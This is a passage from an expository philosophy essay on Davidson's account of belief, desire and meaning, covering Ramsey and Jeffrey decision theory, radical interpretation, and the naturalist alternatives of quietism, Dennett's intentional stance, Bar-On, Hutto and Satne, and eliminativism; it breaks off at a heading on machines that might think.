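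Brinck contrasts this with the British philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of communication, in which a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, and intends the hearer to form it partly by recognizing that intention. Communicating this way requires thoughts about other people's thoughts. In Brinck's version, Anna intends only that Bruno attend to the box as a result of attending to her attention, and everything he needs in order to respond is visible in her face and eyes. Brinck therefore describes joint attention as intentional but not propositional. To support the idea that young children can see a purpose in what people do, she cites evidence from Gergely and his colleagues that fourteen-month-olds take account of a person's circumstances, such as whether her hands were blocked, rather than automatically copying a new action.

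On Brinck's proposal, two people are not attending jointly if they merely happen to stare at the same box, or if one follows the other's gaze without any contact between them. The proposal also gives the interpreter a starting point, since she can identify the object before she knows what the stranger means or believes. Brinck acknowledges that the method is not foolproof, and the interpreter still has to work out the rest of the language. Brinck does not claim to have reduced meaning to anything else, and she holds that a second, linguistic kind of triangulation is still necessary to determine what expressions mean.

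So Brinck answers the interpreter's problem well, but the original charge less well. She requires people who attend jointly to grasp the difference between intentional action and mere behaviour. If grasping this difference means knowing that some movements have a purpose, it is a thought. If it is only a tendency to treat some movements differently from others, it is discrimination again. Anna's intention raises a similar difficulty, because she intends *that* Bruno attend to the box, and an intention that something be so is a propositional attitude. Brinck has shown how people might communicate without thoughts about thoughts, but not how they might communicate without any thoughts. Davidson, who holds that nobody can intend anything without a background of beliefs, would say that Anna and Bruno can do all this because they already think.

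More recent work on joint attention runs into the same problem. When two people attend to something jointly, it seems completely open between them that they are doing so. Scarafone (2024), in *Joint Attention*, describes the temptation to spell this out by saying that each knows that the other knows, that each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Philosophers often point out that no number of such layers seems to be enough. Infants are unlikely to have many of them anyway. For Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, the challenge is to explain informatively what makes attention "truly joint" without crediting twelve-month-olds with too sophisticated an ability to read minds.

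Infants may nevertheless be the best reason to doubt premise 2 of the critic's argument. One-year-olds share attention with adults, and neither "reflex" nor "knowledge that someone has made a mistake" seems to describe this well. Davidson can welcome this point up to a point, since he thinks we lack a vocabulary for the early stages of thought. But if these infants are already thinking, he is wrong to hold that thought requires language. If they are not, the appeal to joint attention has not explained the step from sharing attention to having a belief.

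## Explaining belief, desire and meaning together without defining them

Davidson held that nobody can define belief, desire or meaning in non-psychological terms, or define any one of them in terms of the other two, but he hoped to show exactly how they depend on one another. Several essays in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) discuss how someone could, in principle, work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from a single attitude, without knowing any of them beforehand. His approach resembles Strawson's connective analysis, but it includes a method of measurement, which he took from Ramsey.

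### Ramsey's method

If Anna turns down a bet on a horse, she may think the horse will lose, or she may not care much about the prize. Her choice depends on both her beliefs and the strength of her desires. An observer who knew either one could work out the other from her choices, but an observer starts out knowing neither.

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey assumed that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value. To calculate this, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability that the person gives it, and add up the results. His solution was to look for a proposition, E, that Anna does not care about in itself and believes to degree one half. Suppose we know only that she would rather have a theatre ticket than a cup of tea. We offer her a choice:

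- the ticket if E is true, and the tea if it is false;
- the tea if E is true, and the ticket if it is false.

She would take the first offer if she thought E more likely than not, and the second if she thought it less likely. If she is indifferent between them, she believes E to degree one half, and we can tell this without knowing how much more she wants the ticket.

We can then use E to scale her desires. Let the tea have the value 0 and the ticket 10. If Anna is indifferent between a certain book and a gamble that gives her the ticket if E is true and the tea if it is false, the book has the value 5. If she is indifferent between a scarf and a gamble that gives her the ticket if E is true and the book if it is false, the scarf has the value 7.5. The numbers 0 and 10 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a temperature scale, but once we have set them, her choices determine the other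 values.

Finally, we use these values to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she doesn't care whether Oslo has more inhabitants than Lisbon, and is indifferent between the scarf and a gamble that gives her the ticket if Oslo has more and the tea if it doesn't. If P is her degree of belief that Oslo has more, then 7.5 = 10 × P + 0 × (1 − P), so P is 0.75.

The method works only if Anna's preferences form a consistent pattern. Davidson regards this consistency as part of being rational. If her preferences are consistent, nobody can devise a set of bets that she would accept and that would guarantee her an overall loss.

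### Gambling with wages

Davidson rediscovered Ramsey's result in the 1950s and tested it at Stanford with the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the philosopher Patrick Suppes. They later published a book on the subject, *Decision Making* (1957). In an earlier experiment, Mosteller and Nogee had measured how much their subjects valued sums of money by assuming that the subjects' degrees of belief matched the true odds. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) objected that one could just as well assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, and use the same choices to measure their beliefs. They wanted to measure both value and belief without either assumption.

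Their subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for jobs such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. When a student arrived, he learned that he could gamble with his two dollars' pay instead. If he lost it all, he would have to staple for nothing until the two hours were up. Only one person refused. (The experimenters had promised the employment service that no student would average less than two dollars, but the students did not know this.)

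The experimenters first needed an event like Ramsey's E. Coins did not work because most people in the pilot studies favoured either heads or tails, and dice had the same problem with odd and even numbers. They therefore had dice made with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. A student who thought the two syllables equally likely should bet on whichever paid a cent more, and all nineteen students did so.

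To scale the students' desires, the experimenters next gave losing 4 cents the value −1 and winning 6 cents the value 1. They then looked for a loss, c, that made the student indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c. In that case −1 = ½ × 1 + ½ × (value of losing c), so losing c has the value −3. For someone who valued money in strict proportion to its amount, c would be 14 cents. For one student it was between 10 and 11 cents. Another needed to win between 43 and 50 cents to reach the value 5, where strict proportion would have required only 26.

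These numbers count as measurements only if they predict further choices, since the experimenters could have written down numbers even for a student who chose at random. If losing f cents has the value −5, for instance, an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing f should be as attractive as an even chance of losing 4 cents or losing c, because 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed these checks. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Eight students came back days or weeks later for one or two more sessions, and their new results overlapped with earlier ones in 42 of 48 comparisons.

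Seven of the fifteen then bet on a die that could land on any of four sides. The experimenters used three sets of stakes to measure each student's degree of belief that a particular side would come up. For five students the three measurements agreed, within the limits of the method. Four of these five gave the side a probability below its true value of one quarter, and one of them put it between 0.17 and 0.18. The experiment was small and the bets were simple, but it shows that Ramsey's method can separate some people's beliefs from their desires. Davidson and Suppes (1956) then used a similar design for outcomes other than money in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*.

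### Jeffrey's version

The students could choose between bets only because they understood English. The offer "You win six cents if ZOJ comes up" links a prize to an event, and an experimenter who does not know a person's language cannot tell whether they have understood it. Ramsey's method therefore takes meaning for granted. To avoid this, Davidson turned to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does not rely on gambles.

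Jeffrey assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is how good it would be for the person if it were true, averaged over the various ways in which it could be true. If s and t cannot both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, then:

des(s or t) = [P(s) × des(s) + P(t) × des(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)]

Now let t be the negation of s. "s or not-s" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, so its truth is neither good nor bad news and we can set its desirability at zero. Since P(s) and P(not-s) add up to 1, we get:

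0 = P(s) × des(s) + (1 − P(s)) × des(not-s)

P(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s))

Let s be "Anna has won the raffle", with des(s) = 3 and des(not-s) = −1. Then P(s) = 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4. The good news would be three times as good as the bad news would be bad, so the two balance only if she thinks the bad news three times as likely. The formula gives no answer if Anna doesn't care whether s is true, since both desirabilities are then zero. In Jeffrey's theory, her degree of belief in such a proposition has to be worked out from its connections with things she does care about.

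### From preferences to a language

Jeffrey's propositions are still a problem, because we can't know which proposition a stranger prefers without knowing what his sentences mean. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson therefore replaces propositions with uninterpreted sentences. The evidence consists of the stranger's preferences about which sentences are true.

To apply Jeffrey's formula, the interpreter has to know which sentences are negations of which. Davidson identifies negations from the preferences themselves. If a sentence and its negation were both more desirable than a tautology, the formula would give an impossible probability, such as −1/2 for desirabilities of 3 and 1. So a rational person never prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology.

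Suppose the stranger's language has a word, "blick", that joins two sentences, and we suspect it means "not both". If we are right, "s blick s" is the negation of s, and "v blick (v blick v)" is a tautology, because it means that v and its negation are not both true. The stranger should then never prefer both s and "s blick s" to "v blick (v blick v)". If "blick" meant "and", this rule would fail if he preferred any sentence to any other, because "s blick s" would just mean s and "v blick (v blick v)" would just mean v. Davidson argues that if the rule holds for all sentences, and the stranger is not indifferent between all sentences of the form "s blick s", then "blick" means "not both". The argument assumes that "blick", like "and" or "or", makes the truth of the whole sentence depend only on the truth of its parts.

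Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of "not both", so the interpreter can now find these in the language too. She can use Jeffrey's formula to work out how strongly the stranger believes each sentence, even though she doesn't yet know what any sentence is about.

She then watches what changes these degrees of belief. If the stranger gives a certain sentence a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, she can guess that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. For sentences about things nobody can see directly, she considers which other sentences he treats as evidence for them. She aims for a theory, modelled on Tarski's work, that derives the truth conditions of any sentence in the language from the way its words fit together.

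### Radical interpretation and charity

This extends the project of "Radical Interpretation" (1973), in which the interpreter starts from the sentences that the stranger *holds true*. Ellis explains that Davidson thinks holding a sentence true results from both what the speaker means by it and what he believes. If the stranger holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit runs past, the word may have to do with rabbits, but only if he has noticed them.

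Ramsey dealt with two unknowns by finding a case where one was known. Davidson's counterpart to this step is the *principle of charity*, which tells the interpreter to assume at first that the stranger believes what she would believe in his place. She can then work out what he means, and later attribute errors to him where this makes better sense of what he does. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) explains that Davidson later divided charity into two principles. *Correspondence* requires the interpreter to treat the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and *coherence* requires her to treat them as largely rational. The two can conflict. Suppose a stranger hears a hose drumming on his window, says his usual word for rain and fetches an umbrella. Coherence favours attributing a false belief about rain to him over deciding that his word also covers hoses.

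Davidson admits that charity is less precise than Ramsey's solution. Ramsey tests whether Anna believes E to degree one half, whereas the interpreter has to assume that the stranger mostly agrees with her. Davidson defends this assumption by arguing that she could not understand the stranger at all without it.

The unified theory improves on the earlier project in two ways. It lets the interpreter work out the stranger's degrees of belief, which she needs to see what he counts as evidence for what. It also connects his words with his actions, because people act on their preferences, whereas holding a sentence true does not by itself lead to action.

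Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that neither linguists nor children learn languages in this way. Davidson agrees, but replies that he wanted to know what makes thought and speech understandable to others, not how people actually learn languages.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

Even with simple bets, testing a theory of choice requires assumptions about the person. Davidson and colleagues had to assume that a student's preferences stayed the same throughout the session, since otherwise his choices could not reveal a single pattern. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958) starts from the observation that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options. The Stanford experimenters also suspected that a liking for gambling could distort the value of c, because they found it by comparing a gamble with a sure loss.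 For about a third of the students, they raised or lowered this value by a cent or so and repeated the steps that depended on it.

Physicists also make assumptions and corrections. In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), Davidson does not claim that psychology in general is untestable. He mentions that people largely agree when they hear two notes and tune a third to the midpoint between them, and that their judgements fit together well enough to yield a scale of perceived pitch. He also denies that holism is the problem, since the measurement of length is holistic too.

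Davidson thinks physics has no parallel to the interpreter's use of her own standards of rationality. Suppose a student turns down a bet that looks excellent to us. We may conclude that he dislikes risk, misunderstood the offer or is being irrational. To decide, we ask what it would make sense for him to think and want, and we can judge that only by our own idea of what makes sense. In "What Thought Requires" (2001), Davidson adds that people do not agree on these standards, apart from logic and decision theory, and that we cannot compare ours with someone else's without using our own. Physicists and interpreters also record their results differently. Everyone can agree on the properties of the numbers a physicist uses to keep track of lengths, but an interpreter keeps track of another person's thoughts with her own sentences, as she understands them.

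This casts more doubt on tests of claims about *what* people believe than on tests of claims about how their choices fit together. Four of the nineteen students failed the test, so the theory of choice does rule out some behaviour, provided the students understood the offers. That was safe to assume in the experiment, but in radical interpretation the interpreter has to establish it.

### Why this is not a reduction

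Preferring one sentence to be true rather than another is itself an attitude, and a person can have it only if the sentences mean something to him. Davidson therefore claims only to have shown how someone who could detect this one attitude could work out many others that are harder to detect, not to have reduced attitudes to something non-psychological.

Davidson points out that statements of such preferences are extensional, since they stay true however we refer to the two sentences. But extensional words can still be psychological, and he readily calls this preference a psychological concept. A reduction would also have to explain in non-psychological terms what it is to have the preference. Davidson offers only the practical check that the wrong method of detecting it will probably give results that make no sense.

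Lewis might try to complete the reduction by adding the unified theory to his platitudes and defining preference, belief, desire and meaning together by their causal roles. One obstacle is that the theory describes a perfect logician, who finds any two logically equivalent sentences equally desirable. Real people fall short of this, so Davidson relies on charity to fit the theory to them. Lewis requires only that his own theory be mostly true, so he might accept an approximate fit. The argument about laws did not settle the dispute over whether a causal role can include standards of rationality.

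### Whether the evidence settles the answer

Even before she interprets any words, an interpreter with complete evidence about the stranger's preferences might find that several theories fit it. Suppose that nothing Anna considers in the raffle example has a desirability as low as −3. We can then replace every desirability d with 3d/(d + 3) and multiply each proposition's probability by (d + 3)/3. The new numbers obey Jeffrey's rule and preserve Anna's order of preference. But winning now has a desirability of 1.5 and losing −1.5, and each has a probability of 1/2. Anna's preferences therefore do not settle whether she thinks she has one chance in four or an even chance of winning. Ramsey's method avoids this result, but it has to assume that the prizes attached to E make no difference to how likely she thinks E is.

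Davidson accepts this looseness and compares the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison understates how much the interpretations differ. If one bag weighs three times as much as another in grams, it also does in ounces, but on one of these assignments Anna thinks losing is three times as likely as winning, and on the other she thinks they are equally likely. Davidson can reply that a probability has no significance here apart from the desirability that goes with it, and that the two assignments describe the same pattern of preferences. This is convincing if degrees of belief are only a means of describing that pattern. Ludwig denies that they are, because we also attribute beliefs to ourselves, and we do so without observing our own behaviour.

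He raises a similar objection about meaning. The stranger may hold a sentence true whenever the coffee is ready, but also whenever the machine has just stopped dripping. If the interpreter can start from either reading and reach a theory that fits all the evidence, she cannot treat the two theories as different ways of recording the same facts, because "the coffee is ready" and "the machine has stopped dripping" mean different things in her own language. The evidence would then be too weak to show which theory is right.

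Davidson might compare this with temperature, where we can choose any zero point because numbers have more structure than temperatures do. The interpreter's sentences might likewise draw distinctions that the stranger's don't. Ludwig seems right to answer that this cannot be true of every speaker, since the stranger might speak a language as rich as the interpreter's. The interpreter can rule out some candidates by waiting for the machine to break down before the coffee is ready, but she has no guarantee that only one will remain.

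The philosopher Piers Rawling adds that theories might even differ on which of the stranger's states are beliefs. Charity requires interpreting the stranger so that most of his beliefs come out true, which seems to presuppose a fact about which states are beliefs. Ludwig suggests that charity could instead require most of the beliefs each theory attributes to come out true. This removes the inconsistency, but it leaves Davidson close to a view he rejects, that talk of beliefs is only a useful way of organizing behaviour.

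Ludwig proposes letting the interpreter assume that the stranger resembles her psychologically, an assumption she also needed to deal with the aspect problem. Davidson could accept this and keep his account of how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another, but he would have to give up the claim that behaviour alone gives an interpreter everything she needs.

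## Naturalism without reduction

Naturalists hold that thinking creatures are wholly part of nature. A reduction would show how belief can be too, but one can be a naturalist without expecting a reduction. Davidson didn't expect one, but he was a naturalist because his anomalous monism counts every mental event as physical. His view leaves open why some physical events are thoughts when most are not, and how creatures that think could have come from creatures that don't. Philosophers who do without definitions disagree about whether these questions need answers and what kind of answers they could have.

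### Quietism

*Quietists* hold that meaning and thought are part of nature as they are, and that nobody needs to explain them in terms that someone with no idea of meaning could understand. Barry Stroud thought we can explain what a particular word means, but only by relying on other words whose meaning we take for granted. The best-known defence of such a view is John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994).

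Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, sets out the choice that McDowell wants to escape. Modern science describes nature as a realm of law, in which events have causes but nothing has a meaning or a purpose. Anyone who thinks this description is complete has three options. They can deny that meanings and reasons exist. They can try to reduce talk of reasons to talk of causes and laws, which McDowell calls *bald naturalism*. Or they can place reasons outside nature, which he calls *rampant platonism*. McDowell rejects the assumption behind all three. He argues that nature also includes the ways of living that come naturally to human beings, and that responding to reasons is one of them. Children acquire this ability by growing up among people who already have it, and McDowell calls it *second nature*. Fodor, who reviewed McDowell's book in the *London Review of Books*, grouped Davidson with McDowell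 rather than with the reductionist naturalists.

McDowell and Davidson nevertheless disagree about perception. When Anna looks out and sees that the street is dry, she seems to have a reason to stop believing that it is raining. But Davidson held that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief", because a sensation does not represent anything as being so. On his view, the dry street causes Anna to believe that it is dry, but only her other beliefs can support that belief. McDowell objects that her thinking would then have no rational contact with the street, and it would be hard to see how it could be about the street. He proposes that her experience already has the content that the street is dry, so she takes in a fact, and that fact is her reason.

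Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity?*, finds a gap in this argument. Whether Anna's belief is correct depends on the street, but it does not follow that the street has to *justify* the belief. Beliefs might be the sort of thing that can be correct or incorrect because of something else, such as the believer's dealings with other people, which is what Davidson's triangulation was supposed to show. Lynch goes on to argue that triangulation cannot show this, so he ends up agreeing with McDowell, but for a reason McDowell did not give. Wright has a different complaint. McDowell assumes that causes alone cannot give a belief its content, and Wright thinks this brushes aside the philosophers who have tried to explain how they could. (Millikan's theory is one such attempt.)

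The main difficulty for quietism is that quietists seem to refuse to answer the question. As *Autonomy as Second Nature* (2008) points out, McDowell offers no theory of second nature or of how people acquire it. Instead, he tries to reassure us by comparing it with Aristotle's account of how people acquire a good character. A child becomes fair through upbringing and practice, and nobody concludes that fairness is supernatural just because physicists do not mention it. Quietists can add that the origin of thought looks mysterious only to someone who equates nature with the realm of law.

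This reply refutes one argument that thought *cannot* be natural, but it leaves open how thought arises. We can accept that birds are natural and still ask how flight evolved, and we can likewise ask what changes in a child between the ages of one and five. Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Demystifying Davidson*, quote McDowell's own remark that Davidson's position "smacks of magic". They connect this with Davidson's accepting that thought arose while denying that anyone can explain how. The remark seems to apply equally to a view on which upbringing turns infants into thinkers and philosophers have nothing to add.

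### Dennett's intentional stance

*Interpretationism* is the view that having attitudes consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a version based on prediction. We take the *physical stance* when we predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, and the *design stance* when we predict it from what its makers designed it to do. With people, we usually take the *intentional stance*. We assume that Anna believes what she ought to believe given what she has seen, wants what she ought to want given her needs, and will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

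In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict human movements from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and tells her husband that he may bring his boss to dinner if he picks up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by an immense calculation, and would be amazed that the human managed without one. Dennett concludes that someone who describes only the physics misses a real pattern.

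In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what "really there" means. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that nobody can touch but that help us describe real forces. Other abstract points are just as well defined but too useless to take as seriously, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks Dennett has ever lost.

Dennett's test for patterns uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If each row consists of ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, sending that rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Nine misprinted dots would add about ten bits each, so the total would be far below 900. If every dot is random, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter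 than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Beliefs and desires would pass this test because they let us summarize a huge record of a person's movements in a few sentences, with some exceptions.

This explains why talking about beliefs is so useful, even if they don't correspond neatly to individual brain states. But interpreting someone is itself an attitude, so there may be a regress. If Anna has beliefs because Bruno can interpret her, Bruno must have beliefs too, and he has them only because someone else can interpret him, and so on. "The Intentional Stance" (2014), a blog post that shares its title with Dennett's 1987 book, objects that his approach "has us chasing our tail".

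Dennett can reply that Anna only has to be interpretable, even if nobody interprets her, just as the striped picture has a short description even if nobody looks at it. This stops the regress, because Anna can have beliefs without an actual interpreter. But the account is still circular, because what Anna believes depends on what an interpreter *would* attribute to her, and attributing something is an attitude. The definition of red things as those that would look red has the same structure.

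An interpretationist might try to avoid the circularity by leaving out interpreters and appealing only to the length of the description. Suppose the shortest account of Anna's movements contains a symbol, K, for the condition that sends her to the umbrella stand. The account's brevity does not make K stand for the belief that it is raining rather than the belief that her hair is about to get wet. We read K as the belief about rain because that reading makes sense of her to us. To give K a content without relying on a reader, we would need a theory like Lewis's or Millikan's, which would again be an attempt at reduction.

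Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) offers another reply. It allows a clever system to be explained as a team of less clever ones, provided that each is made up of still simpler ones and the simplest do jobs that a mechanism could do. Interpreters might similarly consist of parts that track and predict things without having any beliefs. If so, a world without interpreters could come to contain some. Dennett does not think tracking turns into interpreting at an exact point.

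A drawback of this approach is that very simple things qualify for the intentional stance. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, for Dennett, anything is an *intentional system* if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally. Stich quotes an early passage in which Dennett separates this from the question of whether the thing really has beliefs. By the time of "True Believers", Dennett held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. He could then distinguish a person from a thermostat only by how much the stance helps and how rich the pattern is.

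### The missing vocabulary

Dennett's gradual picture conflicts with Davidson's "The Emergence of Thought" (1997). Davidson does not deny that thought has a history. He doubts that anyone can describe its early stages, for the following reasons:

1. Nobody can have just one belief, or have beliefs without desires.
2. So beliefs, desires and intentions cannot arise one after another.
3. If we describe an early stage in psychological words, we attribute the whole network to a creature that does not have it yet.
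4. If we describe it in physical words, we may leave nothing out, but we will not have explained how thought arose, because no laws match physical descriptions with mental ones.

A mouse with suitable vocal cords could learn to make the sound "cheese", but the sound would mean nothing to it. Infants begin in much the same way. Davidson writes that we can describe them as mindless or as thinking, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

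Davidson does offer one way to measure progress, by ranking languages according to what it takes to state the meanings of their sentences. The simplest language has only names and predicates, so its sentences are finite in number and we could match each with one of our own without dividing it into parts. Words such as "not" and "and" make the number of sentences infinite, but we still do not need to divide the basic sentences. We have to relate predicates to objects only when a language has words such as "some" and "all". Davidson thinks this is the first stage at which we have positive evidence that speakers attribute properties to things. The scale is precise, but it ranks languages, and the child whose mind we wanted to describe may not have a language yet.

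The second step of the argument also proves less than Davidson needs, because attitudes that cannot arise one at a time could still arise gradually. A village can become a town as houses, shops and streets accumulate, even though no single house makes it a town. Likewise, a whole network of states could become more like a network of beliefs. We would need a description of such a network partway through the change.

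### Fear of a dog, and belief that there is a dog

Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, looks for this description in how animals and infants express themselves. She calls Davidson's position *continuity scepticism* because it leaves human thought without an intelligible natural history. But she is also not satisfied with the alternative from Grice, who imagined a creature that yelps on purpose to make another creature think it is in pain, and built his account of language from there. A creature with such an intention already has thoughts about thoughts, and explaining how it came to have them is as hard as explaining language.

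Bar-On's middle way starts from behaviour that directs attention both to an animal's state and to something in the world. When a dog cowers, it shows another dog that it is afraid, how afraid it is, what it is afraid of and that it may be about to slink away. A meerkat on guard keeps its eyes on the predator when it gives an alarm call, so that the others can see where the danger is. The call also varies with the urgency of the threat.

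She calls the states expressed in this way *prepositional* attitudes, such as fear *of* a rival or anger *at* one, in contrast to propositional attitudes such as believing *that* a rival is near. Prepositional attitudes can be complex without having separate parts for separate concepts. She illustrates this with an idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Suppose that in some notation the letter "a" stands for a particular ball, and italic type represents things as red. An italic "a" then represents the ball as red, although it contains no separate word for red. Similarly, a dog's cowering might indicate both a rival and the degree of danger without being a sentence.

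Bar-On adds that a creature's thoughts do not go beyond what it can communicate. This is doubtful, because many animals seem to know far more than they ever show one another. She replies that the processes an animal uses to find its way may be more like those people use to ride a bicycle than like thoughts that go through their minds, but she leaves a full defence of the principle for later.

Bar-On's examples show that Davidson exaggerated how limited our vocabulary is. "Very frightened of that dog and about to run" describes more than a reflex and less than a belief. The examples do less to explain how the concept of objectivity arises. Bar-On suggests that animals that respond to each other's expressions might apprehend a gap between their own take on a situation and another's. But the dilemma about awareness arises here too, since apprehending such a gap may be no more than responding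 to a difference. Her vocabulary is also psychological throughout, so it describes an intermediate stage in the emergence of thought and not how that process begins.

### Minds without content

Hutto and Satne think it is a mistake to look for an intermediate kind of content, between none and the kind our thoughts have. They return to Malcolm's dog, which barks up the wrong tree. They agree with Davidson that nothing in its behaviour settles whether it is thinking about a cat, an animal or just something to chase, but they deny that it must therefore be mindless. On their view, the dog's attitude is directed at the cat but has no content, so it does not represent the cat as being up the tree or any other way. When we say that the dog "thinks the cat is up there", we use a sentence of our own to indicate what the dog is directed at.

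They argue that contentless attitudes are mainly a product of evolution, and that content arises only when creatures that already have such attitudes take part in practices with shared norms, above all language. This could help Davidson answer the charge of circularity. A child and an adult could both attend to a table because of how human beings evolved, before the child has any thoughts about tables. The awareness that triangulation needs at the start would then be more than a disposition but not yet a thought.

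The problem returns at the next step, because creatures whose attitudes cannot be true or false must develop a practice in which something can be true or false. Bar-On complains that Hutto and Satne only gesture at public artefacts and the cultural environment humans have built, and that such explanations themselves rely on intentional notions. Hutto and Satne also discuss Sultanescu's 2015 objection that however many steps a theory has between contentless and contentful attitudes, one can always ask how a creature gets from the last step to content. They agree that nobody could fill every gap, and compare the attempt to one of Zeno's paradoxes. They are right that an explanation does not have to describe every intermediate state. But it should describe at least one way a practice among creatures without contentful attitudes could make some of their sounds false, and Hutto and Satne leave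 most of that work to the social and natural sciences.

### An experiment with infants

Davidson wrote that he was thankful not to be a developmental psychologist. In *Davidson's Challenge*, Butterfill treats the same passage as setting a task, and argues that research on infants needs new conceptual tools because the existing ones were made for describing adults.

The study of fourteen-month-olds that Brinck cited, "Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants" (György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 2002), shows why. Each infant watched an adult switch on a light by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Her hands lay free on the table for one group, while for the other she held a blanket around herself with both hands, as if she were cold. When the infants had a chance to play with the light a week later, 69 per cent of those who had seen her hands free touched it with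 their heads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

The psychologists inferred that infants judge whether an action makes sense in the circumstances. On this view, when the adult used her head although her hands were free, the infants assumed that using the head had some point. When her hands were busy, they took that to be her reason, and because their own hands were free, they had no such reason to copy her. Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011. To lean forward that far, an infant has to rest both hands on the table. The adult with free hands had done the same, so the infants could match her movement to one of their own. They could not do this when she was wrapped in a blanket.

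On the first explanation, infants have something close to the idea of a reason before they can talk, which would be a serious problem for Davidson. On the second, they may have only a good match between what they see and what they can do. The groups were small, and the percentages alone do not favour either explanation. But the two explanations predict different behaviour from infants when the adult's hands are free but not on the table, so psychologists can test them. Psychologists can start without the right words for the infant's state, and may find better ones as experiments rule out some of the descriptions.

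### Doing without belief

*Eliminativists* conclude that there are no beliefs. Quine remarked in *Word and Object* (1960) that one can take the irreducibility of intentional vocabulary to show either that we cannot do without it or that it has no basis, and he chose the second. Paul Churchland gave the best-known argument for eliminativism in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). He regards everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a bad theory, which he calls *folk psychology*. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and that its categories do not match those of neuroscience. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they eventually rejected rather than reduced to something else. Churchland expects the same to happen to belief.

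One objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself, since Churchland apparently believes that there are no beliefs. Churchland replies that this assumes the theory in dispute, and he seems right. In his parody of the objection, someone who thinks that life requires a vital spirit tells a sceptic, "If you had no vital spirit, you would be dead, so you could not deny that there is one." But Churchland still needs to explain what he is doing when he puts his view forward, if he is not stating a belief.

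Dennett's more substantial reply is that without the predictive power of folk psychology, people could have no joint projects or relationships at all. If Bruno tells Anna on Monday that he will meet her outside a bookshop on Friday, she can predict where his body will be in four days' time, which no neuroscientist could do by examining his brain. Folk psychology is also not at fault for failing to explain sleep, since nobody sleeps for a reason. Churchland can point out that false theories sometimes predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. But astronomers gave up Ptolemy's theory for one that explained the same observations better, and there is no comparable replacement for the explanation that Anna took an umbrella because she believed that it was raining.

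The step from "irreducible" to "unreal" is also weak. Chemists abandoned phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better, not because nobody could define phlogiston in other terms. Chairs are real even though nobody can define "chair" in the language of physics. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), where he held that belief and similar concepts are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to reject them because nobody can say exactly when they apply in every possible state of the world.

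### How the options compare

| Option | What it explains | Whether it avoids the circle | How it fits with science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietism | How experience can give reasons, but not how thinkers arise | No, and quietists see no need to | It conflicts with no findings but gives scientists nothing to test |
| Dennett's interpretationism | Why attributing beliefs predicts behaviour | It stops the regress, but content still depends on a possible interpreter | Well, since prediction is its test |
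| Bar-On's expressive behaviour | What a state between reflex and belief could be like | No, because fear and anger are psychological | Well, since biologists can study calls and displays |
| Hutto and Satne's contentless minds | How creatures could share attention without thoughts | Only until truth and falsity come in | Fairly well, if biologists can explain directedness |
| Eliminativism | Nothing about belief, since it denies that there is any | Yes, by giving up the concept | It defers to neuroscience but has no substitute for everyday predictions |

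Only eliminativism avoids the circle completely, and it does so by giving up what we wanted to explain. At least some of the other four views are compatible. Someone could agree with McDowell that seeing a dry street gives Anna a reason, with Dennett that attributing beliefs to her captures a real pattern, and with Bar-On that simpler patterns came first. Verheggen's view could also be added. Combining these views seems the most promising course for a naturalist without a reduction, because researchers could still study particular questions about infants and animals even if nobody ever defines belief.

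The combination would still contain a disagreement about what it takes to be a believer. For Dennett, it is enough that a creature's behaviour fits the pattern, regardless of its past or what it is made of. For Hutto and Satne, content depends on taking part in practices with shared norms, and for Verheggen it depends on a past that includes conversations about a shared world. Swampman's behaviour fits the pattern as soon as he walks out of the swamp, so he is already a believer by Dennett's test, but he is not one by Verheggen's because he has had no conversations.

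## Davidson on machines that might think

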